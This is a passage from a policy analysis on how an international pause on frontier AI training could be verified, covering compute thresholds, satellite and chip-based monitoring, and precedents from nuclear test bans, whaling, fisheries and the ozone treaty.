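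A state can monitor the others itself, the parties can inspect each other, or a neutral body can inspect them all. Only the first option needs no agreement. States already watch each other with satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think these methods may work for AI without the other state's cooperation. But outsiders struggle to check the results. If Washington accused Beijing of a breach on secret evidence, other governments would have to take Washington's word for it.

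With a treaty, the United States and China could inspect each other's data centres without a common organisation. A neutral body, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would need a founding agreement, staff and a budget. Since both options require an agreement, two rivals could start by relying on their own intelligence and agree on inspections later. A treaty can also make intelligence gathering easier. American and Soviet (later Russian) arms treaties, from SALT I to New START, forbade each side from interfering with the other's monitoring.

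A state that sells chips can also make checks a condition of sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspecting data centres remotely by video and comparing a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business. It suggests that such checks could serve as a trial for later international agreements.

### How large a training run can outsiders see?

The number of chips that a training run needs is

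N = C / (r × u × t)

where C is the total number of operations, r is the number of operations a chip performs per second at full speed, u is the share of full speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has an r of about 10^15. If u is 40% and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^24 needs about 320.

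Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Data centres that large need large cooling equipment that few other buildings of similar size have. The estimate comes from a single analysis. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better.

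Koopmanschap and Barten also list the training limits that researchers have proposed. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, would forbid runs above 10^27 operations, *Building the Pause Button* would forbid runs above 10^25, and MIRI's draft has the lowest limits. For a 90-day run, these limits correspond to very different data centres:

| Limit in operations | Who proposes it | H100s needed | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
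|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |
| 10^26 | None of these | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes, unless someone hid it |
| 10^25 | *Building the Pause Button* | 3,200 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10^24 | MIRI, for new models | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10^23 | MIRI, for further training of finished models | 32 | 0.03 MW | No |

Governments could check compliance with a limit of 10^26 largely from outside, at least if a state did not try to hide its data centres. If it did, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. Large sites are also few enough to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

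Lower limits protect better against a breakout but are harder to check. MIRI's limits are far too low to check by satellite, and electricity records wouldn't solve the problem, because hundreds of thousands of watts is an ordinary load for a mid-sized business. Checking a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore require knowing where the chips are, which depends on the cooperation of the state that has them.

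By the same formula, 10,000 chips would take about ten months to finish a run of 10^26 operations. A pause of several years would therefore need to limit the size of unmonitored clusters as well as total operations. MIRI's draft sets the cluster limit at 16 H100s.

### Counting the chips

Satellites can't see data centres below a certain size, so the parties need access to each other's sites to check those. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long the main verification methods would take to develop, assuming strong political support. Both worked at MIRI, which wants a halt and so has an interest in finding that one can be verified, but they are frank about which methods are unfinished.

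| Method | What it detects | Time until ready | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Under 1 year | How many chips a country has, and where |
| Cameras and checks at data-centre gates | Chips that someone adds, removes or alters | Under 2 years | The building's layout and equipment |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Connections fast enough for a large training run | Under 1 year | Very little |
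| Power and network readings | Departures from approved work | Under 2 years | Some code, while inspectors set it up |
| Re-running part of the declared work | False records of what chips did | 1–5 years | Ideally, only whether the record is true |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Forbidden operations | 2–5 years | Ideally, only whether the chip complied |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything staff know about, including secret sites | Under 1 year | Whatever staff disclose |

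In the simplest method, each country declares its AI data centres and the identity of every chip in them, and inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but 320 are missing, enough for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors checked 90 chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling therefore works well at declared sites, even against a small diversion, but it can't reveal an undeclared site.

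New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. In the longer term, chips could report their approximate location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years, because existing chips probably aren't secure enough against a capable government.

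Physical inspection is the most mature of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. To limit what inspectors see, Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. The Pentagon's deployment of commercial AI on classified networks could make that separation harder.

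### Checking what the chips are running

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. The most common permitted work is *inference*, in which a finished model answers requests. Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, so inspectors can't tell from a single operation which one a chip is doing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre show its chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little was left for a forbidden training run. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 0.7 million of them. The operator would have to account for about 97% of its chips' time to rule out such a run. If the limit were 10^26 operations, it would not have to account for any, because the whole site couldn't finish a forbidden run in 90 days.

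A margin of 3% is very tight, because honest records could be wrong by much more. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a run declared at 10^25 operations actually takes 1.5 × 10^25.

Limiting the links between chips avoids this accounting problem. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a few dozen or a few hundred chips can run inference and send out little more than text. A treaty could divide chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without seeing any code. Operators would lose some otherwise permitted uses, such as generating video, which needs faster connections.

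How well this works depends on the limit. A single group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but less than eight months for one of 10^24. Enforcing MIRI's limit would require much smaller groups or additional checks.

The other methods examine more directly what a data centre runs. Inspectors could watch it run an approved model, record its power use and network traffic, and later check only that the readings still match. In another method, the operator would keep detailed records of its work, and a second data centre that both governments trust would re-run parts of that work to see whether it gets the same results. No such data centre exists, and building one would require both governments to trust its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence without trusted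 chips at the monitored site. A device would record a *hash*, a short code calculated from data, for all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. The operator could later be required to show that its declared work matches the hashes, but someone would still have to decide whether that work was allowed.

Governments can make up for immature verification technology by granting inspectors more access. Inspectors who can read all the code don't need secure processors or a trusted data centre, but this access would also expose the most secrets. A pause that began next year would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one that began in five years, provided someone did the research in the meantime. Scher wrote in June 2026 that checks on chip use still need significant development, and Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until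 that work is done.

### Asking the people who would know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can reveal both secret sites and false records at known ones. Inspectors would interview staff in a neutral place, with the staff's safety guaranteed. Whistleblowers would have a secure channel for reporting violations and, if necessary, asylum.

Whether whistleblowers expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew of a secret training run and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be about 10%. These figures are only illustrative. People would be less likely to report a violation if the state could punish their families, which is why Scher suggests extending asylum to relatives. But a large project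 is easier to detect because it has more chips to find and more people who might talk.

### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

Limits on compute do not cover research that makes each operation more productive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on some of that research, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. The paper lists 28 measures: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring known organisations, five for checking declared chips and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

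Research is hard to monitor because it can use very few chips. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size.

Small experiments are often misleading, however, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore usually have to test their ideas at scale, and Scher would use this to catch secret research. Inspectors would review the training code on every large monitored cluster and look for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory might still make a discovery, but it couldn't use it on those clusters without exposing itself.

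Frontier research also depends on relatively few people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the relevant skills and expects most of them to stop if the work becomes a crime. Total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though Scher calls this speculative. The estimate also assumes that governments enforce the ban at home. A government running a secret project would protect its researchers from prosecution, so the estimate applies better to companies and academics than to a state programme.

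States could quickly start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They could also soon ask several employees of a laboratory to attest in writing that it is doing no banned research, though these statements would do little against a competent cheat. Scher would also station auditors in high-risk laboratories, much like the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes for companies. The United States has had resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

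A human auditor from a rival country would see a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Scher therefore prefers that an AI system screen the code and report only possible violations. Both governments would have to trust the system to do this competently and honestly, and the inspectors would have to confirm that it had received all the code. None of this is ready. Scher acknowledges that the same tools could also help a government suppress legitimate research or spy on political opponents.

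AI systems may soon make human sources less useful. A secret project that relies on AI for its research needs chips and a capable enough model, but few people who could reveal it. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for this reason. A ban on research would be easier to verify if it began before AI could do most of the research.

### Is AI restraint impossible to verify?

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that a pause would depend on trust that rivals don't have. He says AI relies on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy, and writes, "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He prefers restraints that each state has its own reasons to observe, such as human control over lethal force.

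Amir is right about data, algorithms and talent, but compute is far more concentrated. A treaty could also limit training without model inspections, because inspectors would only need to establish how the chips had been used. Amir points out that the Chinese company SMIC made advanced chips for Huawei despite American export controls, but China never accepted those controls. If it joined a treaty, it would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's factories, which are publicly known.

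For a limit near 10^26, satellites and chip counts would probably give a good chance of discovering a violation, and deterrence doesn't require certainty. This answers much of David Sacks's claim that the United States "can't verify" a Chinese promise, though his doubts are much more reasonable for a limit of 10^24 or a ban on research. Some Chinese researchers also take verification seriously. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on.

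The most serious technical objection to relying on satellites is that algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today will take fewer than 10,000 in about 13 months, and about 320 in a little over four years. The work chips do per watt also rises about 1.6-fold each year, so the power a run needs falls even faster. Satellites would then be able to detect the most worrying runs for only about the first year of a pause.

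Scher and Thiergart reply that the parties can monitor more chips as training methods improve, and that whoever has the most compute will usually still have the best models. This compute advantage is less helpful in a pause, because the frontier stops advancing. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as training runs get smaller. The best remedy is to slow the improvement of training methods, but a long pause would then depend on the research restrictions that are hardest to check.

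**Distributed training** lets developers spread one run over several data centres, so the size of the largest building no longer limits the size of the largest run. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for big buildings, and may have to include sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. This would work, but monitoring would become more expensive and intrusive. Limits on the links between chips would also become less reliable.

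**Existing chips** have already left the factory, so tracking can't start there. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Those chips could form about 30 clusters, each able to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 3,000 clusters, each able to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

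They reply that the parties have to find these chips only once. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, and each discovery shrinks it. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start recording who owns existing chips now, before any treaty. If factories kept producing, tracked chips would soon outnumber the old ones. A production freeze would help preserve each side's response window, but it would leave untracked chips with a larger share of the world's compute.

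## How have rival states agreed to stop an activity before?

From late 1958 to August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, even though they had no treaty or inspectors. This is the closest precedent for an AI pause, because rivals halted work on a technology that each considered vital to its security. Later agreements on whaling, fishing and the ozone layer had much less to do with security, and some worked better.

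### The test moratorium of 1958–61

According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. People around the world came to fear the radioactive dust, or fallout, that these explosions spread. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on the other two to follow.

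Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to study how governments could check a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to suspend US testing for a year from the start of treaty talks unless the Soviet Union tested (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). Britain did not want to stop before its own weapons were good enough, so the United States changed its law to share more weapons information with British scientists, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*. Each of the three governments decided for itself to stop and could resume without the others' consent.

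The moratorium survived an early breach, when the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks opened on 31 October 1958. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension. The American promise expired at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said he considered the country free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. The moratorium covered only explosions, and he said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. A compute threshold similarly covers training runs but not research.

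The treaty talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the visits. New American data then suggested that the monitoring posts could reliably detect only underground explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Burr and Montford write that the Americans had overestimated the problem, but at the time the data strengthened opponents of a ban.

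On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it carried out more than 40 tests in two months. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961), an American intelligence estimate written a week after the announcement, gives the main motives as the military's need for tests, particularly for missile defence, and the crisis over Berlin. A Soviet negotiator later said that his country could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons, according to the Office's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A state behind in AI could give the same reason for leaving a pause.

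France had stayed outside the moratorium and tested four weapons in the Sahara. Time's *Russia* reported that the Soviet statement named France as one of the chief culprits. *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*, in Papers Past, reported Moscow Radio's claim that the United States had obtained French test data. The intelligence estimate does not mention French tests as a motive, so they were probably more of an excuse than a cause. But a state that stays out of an AI pause can give the parties the same excuse, especially if it is an ally of one of them.

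The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, but its first atmospheric tests came in April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union's. Kennedy delayed partly because he worried about world opinion and needed British permission to use Christmas Island. But he also found that a country cannot stay ready to resume testing. He explained in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that top scientists will not concentrate on preparing an experiment that may never take place, and that laboratories cannot stand by waiting for a rival to cheat. He promised never to offer another uninspected moratorium. In Gan's model of an AI pause, even a two-month delay in restarting makes cooperation break down much sooner. AI companies could keep their data centres busy with existing models, but they would have the same trouble keeping their best researchers ready.

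### The 1963 treaty

Negotiators spent much of the next two years arguing about how many inspections to allow. The usual American figure was 20 a year, enough to cover about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The United States later came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet Union offered two or three. In late 1962, after conversations held without an interpreter, Soviet officials thought the chief American negotiator had offered two to four, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

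The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that ten of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that every visit to a test site exposed the test. Three inspections would then have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, eight a 58% chance, and 20 a 90% chance. But if there were only one secret test, even 20 inspections would have only a 20% chance of finding it. The difficulty of catching a single violation is a serious problem for an AI pause, because a cheat may need only one successful training run.

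Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". His worry fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal secrets. In July 1963 he refused inspections altogether, and the three governments removed underground tests from the proposed ban. Each could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments, so they no longer needed inspectors. They then agreed on a text in ten days. The treaty entered into force that October, and amending it requires a majority of all parties, including all three original ones.

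France and China refused to join the treaty. Kennedy had hoped that it would isolate China and pressure it to stop its weapons programme. He also had his negotiator ask about joint action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first weapon in October 1964. France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, because the countries that had tested most moved their tests underground. But it did little to slow the arms race, and the United States ran more tests after 1963 than before. An AI agreement that covered only training runs visible by satellite would also be easy to check, but it would similarly move development to places that are harder to see.

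### The 1996 treaty that has not entered into force

In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, negotiated a ban on all nuclear explosions. India blocked the text, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but the vote could not make India join.

India's refusal still matters because of the treaty's rule on entry into force. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states, all with nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. Russia, China and Britain had insisted on a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone.

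Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, 179 states have ratified it, but it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. Kommersant notes that the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

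Even so, states have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The established nuclear powers probably found it easier to stop because they already had enough data to maintain their weapons with computer simulations. Each also knows that if it tests, others could follow. This restraint is now under strain. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025, and that in November 2026 a Russian diplomat repeated that Moscow would respond to any American test with "proportionate" measures.

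The treaty's monitoring network has progressed much further than the treaty. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, told Kommersant that more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are ready and that it can detect an explosion of 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and finished the last one shortly after revoking its ratification. States could likewise build an AI monitoring system before agreeing on what to forbid. But the treaty's inspections cannot begin until it enters into force, so inspectors cannot settle the American accusation that China has tested in secret, which China denies.

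When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it declared that it accepted verification but opposed its "abuse", including the use of espionage or human intelligence (Dutch Treaty Database, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). It might object on the same grounds to the interviews and whistleblower programmes that researchers recommend for finding secret AI projects.

### Whaling: a vote that dissenters could escape

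The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. In July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. That was one vote more than it needed. Any state can join the Commission, and many of those that voted for the moratorium did not hunt whales.

Members of the International Whaling Commission are not bound by a decision if they object in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to its moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan later withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fishing in American waters, but it kept killing whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption. Norway resumed commercial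 whaling in 1993 under its objection, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

The International Whaling Commission meant to review its moratorium on commercial whaling by 1990, but lifting it takes another three-quarters vote, which the whaling states have never won. If a similar group of states voted on an AI pause, the states without an AI industry could keep it in place for decades, and the leading developers would probably leave the agreement.

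Whaling states mainly monitored their own compliance, and they had a poor record. Before the moratorium, Soviet fleets had concealed about 180,000 kills over three decades, despite having national inspectors on board. The moratorium still cut commercial catches by about 90%. Whaling was already in decline, which made it easier to give up.

### Driftnets: a recommendation backed by trade threats

In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the open Pacific with nets up to about 50 kilometres long, which also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. The UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions against these nets, all without a vote. The 1989 resolution recommended a moratorium by mid-1992 unless a region had effective conservation measures based on sound statistics, which put the burden of proof on the states that wanted to fish. The 1990 resolution repeated the call,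 and the 1991 resolution asked for a worldwide moratorium by the end of 1992.

The UN General Assembly could not compel anyone to stop driftnet fishing, but the United States could, through a 1992 law that denied port access to driftnet ships and threatened import bans against countries that kept using the nets. Taiwan gave up its driftnet fleet although it had no seat at the UN, so a state outside the deciding body can still comply if it depends on trade with a member.

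Aircraft and patrol ships can find driftnet vessels at sea. Under a 1993 agreement, Chinese fisheries officers travelled on US Coast Guard ships and helped board suspected Chinese vessels. The two countries have therefore carried out checks together, though only on fishing boats, where neither had military secrets to protect. The large legal fleets stopped using driftnets, but illegal driftnet fishing continued for years, particularly in the Mediterranean.

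### The Central Arctic Ocean: stopping before starting

In 2018, nine states and the European Union agreed not to let their ships fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean until scientists knew more about the fish and the parties had rules for managing them. The states are the United States, Russia, China, Canada, Norway, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands). The Central Arctic Ocean agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters, which ice had kept closed to fishing fleets.

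All ten parties had to ratify the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement before it took effect in June 2021, and decisions on substance need consensus. It runs for 16 years and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. Each party controls its own ships, and all of them share a research programme. The agreement has remained in force since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and no commercial fishing has begun in the area it covers.

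Agreeing not to fish in the central Arctic was the easiest case because nobody had to give up an existing income. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts weapons that already exist, while their draft agreement on superintelligence would prevent a technology from existing, as a 1995 protocol did for blinding laser weapons. The comparison works for superintelligence, since nobody has built it. But companies already earn money from the models they build while working towards it, whereas no one earned money from preparing to fish in the central Arctic.

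### The ozone layer: trade limits and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. It required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in January 1989. The parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them. Since 1990, the vote must also include majorities of both the developing and the other countries. In practice, the parties have always agreed by consensus.

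A similar rule for AI would need different numbers. The United States has received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, so it could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself. China has received about 10%, so the agreement could start without China unless the requirement were above 90%. At that level, the other countries, which together have received 18%, could also block the agreement. It would be simpler to name the United States and China in the text.

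The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and financial aid brought in states that might have stayed out. Parties had to stop trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, so a country outside risked losing supplies and customers. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to help poorer countries change their factories. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits. Every UN member is now a party.

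Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. The parties to the protocol have ended almost all production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

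*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body for advanced AI, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because states replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with safer substitutes. Companies lost little because they could sell the substitutes. Narrow AI systems for medicine or engineering could replace part of what frontier models offer, but probably not enough to make developers indifferent to a ban.

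### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided, and by what rule | Who stayed out | How others could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three governments, each for itself | France | Their own intelligence | Held for almost three years, then collapsed |
| Test ban, 1963 | Three governments by agreement; others could join | France and China | Their own instruments | Far less fallout; testing went underground |
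| Test ban, 1996 | 44 named states must all ratify | Nine of the 44 | A global network; no inspections yet | Not in force, but fewer than 12 tests in three decades |
| Whaling, 1982 | Three-quarters vote, with a right to object | Norway and, at times, Japan and Iceland | Mostly national inspectors | Catches fell by about nine-tenths |
| Driftnets, 1989–91 | General Assembly, without a vote | No major fleet | Ships and aircraft | Legal fleets stopped; some illegal fishing |
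| Central Arctic, 2018 | Ten parties by consensus | No state with a large stake | Each party controls its ships | No commercial fishing |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | Two-thirds vote to tighten limits | China and India at first; now nobody | National reports and air samples | Almost all production ended |

**Agreement was easier when few states were needed**, but only if the treaty did not also require others to join. Three governments settled the text of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, while the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because nine of the states it requires have not ratified it. Even if it had required only the five recognised nuclear powers, three ratifications would still be missing.

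How much states valued the activity probably mattered more than the voting rule. States gave up Arctic fishing before it had begun, whaling when it was in decline, CFCs when they had substitutes, and nuclear testing after about 2,000 tests. An earlier moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet military still badly wanted to test.

States could do without inspectors under the 1963 partial nuclear test ban because **violations were easy to detect**. Scientists were likewise able to detect new emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas. Whaling violations were much harder to detect, and Soviet fleets cheated for decades. But detection alone does not stop a state that is willing to be seen, as the Soviet Union was when it openly resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

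The evidence that a fixed term helps is weaker. Ten parties accepted a 16-year ban on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where they had little to lose. In 1958, the American promise to stop nuclear testing for one year made the testing moratorium easier to start, but after the promise expired, both sides continued the moratorium without an agreed rule for ending it. The whaling moratorium had a review date but no end date, and Japan eventually left.

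Payment worked best for the ozone layer, where the fund and the trade limits reinforced each other. The weapons information that Britain received in 1958 was also a kind of payment. Driftnet fleets stopped mainly because their countries risked losing trade. Trade threats cost the states making them less than payments do, but they work only on weaker countries, so neither the United States nor China could easily use them to force the other into an AI pause.

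### Where AI differs

AI is worth far more to its developers than whales were to whalers or CFCs were to their manufacturers. Anthropic alone sought a valuation close to $1 trillion in 2026, while the ozone fund has spent a few billion dollars in more than three decades. No government is likely to compensate the leading companies in full for a long pause. Compensating poorer states for giving up a chance to catch up would cost much less, and the ozone fund is a useful model for doing so.

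AI also has military uses, which makes the nuclear cases more relevant than the environmental ones. The nuclear record is discouraging for formal agreements and somewhat better for informal restraint. Arms inspections are uncommon outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other weapons, and states have abandoned one of those. If a military programme depended on frontier AI, both governments would have a reason to refuse inspections, as Khrushchev did.

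*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Nearly five years passed between the opening of the Geneva talks in 1958 and the 1963 treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a compute threshold proposed at the start of such talks would be more than 180 times too high by the end. Governments have sometimes moved faster. The driftnet moratorium took three years from the first resolution to the deadline, and Eisenhower made his offer a day after the experts' report. Of these arrangements, only an informal halt like his could keep up with AI, but it is also the least stable.

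A training run is harder to detect than most of these activities were. Instruments can detect a 500-ton explosion on the other side of the world, but satellites cannot find the few hundred chips needed for a run at MIRI's limit. The 1963 treaty is therefore a fair model for a limit near 10^26 operations, which states could largely check from outside. It is a poor model for MIRI's lower limit, which would raise the same dispute over inspections that blocked a full test ban.

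The benefits of partial participation may also be different for AI. Each cut in atmospheric testing, whaling or CFC production did some good even while other states carried on. The 1963 treaty reduced fallout although France and China still tested in the atmosphere. If the main danger from AI is that someone builds a system nobody can control, a single determined developer could undo the whole benefit of a pause. If the danger comes mostly from misuse or haste, partial participation would help more, because fewer companies would be racing and fewer dangerous models would exist. A government's view of the risk therefore affects how much it should learn from agreements that succeeded without every state.

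## By what steps could an agreement begin and then take in the other states?

The United States and China would probably have to begin with something much smaller than a pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for MIRI's draft treaty, so they propose reaching it in stages. Governments would start with confidence-building and transparency measures, take more demanding steps as political will grew, and adopt the full agreement last. Arms control has often developed this way, and governments could take the early steps now.

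The steps could roughly follow the order in which verification methods become available. On Scher and Thiergart's timetable, chip registries could be ready well before secure processors. The two governments could therefore exchange lists of their large data centres first, then cap the largest training runs, and only later lower the cap and restrict research.

Going slowly would make an agreement harder to enforce. A treaty only has to control training until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, the parties also have to control how people run it, which Scher and colleagues think would take more invasive monitoring. Chips would also spread to more places in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, governments that spent two years on preliminary steps would need a limit nine times lower for the same protection, or about 10^23 FLOP instead of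 MIRI's 10^24.

### Preparing to slow down without deciding to

IFP published 23 recommendations in August 2026 in response to the employees' letter. IFP treats slowing down as an option to prepare, because it finds good evidence that AI is taking over AI research but much less evidence about how dangerous this will be. In its version of pacing, the government would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI.

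Such thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to agree now. Someone who expects no sudden acceleration gives up nothing by accepting a limit he thinks no company will reach.

IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability gains and to prepare verification measures. In the United States, a consortium led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry would develop the verification technology. It would provide hardware for testing verification methods, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Chinese engineers would eventually have to test the equipment too, or build their own, for the results to persuade Beijing. Other countries' AI institutes would work on the same guidelines and methods, so they could take part before any treaty existed.

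The recommendations also include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to give the United States more time and leverage. Chinese state media attacked Amodei's September essay for combining similar proposals.

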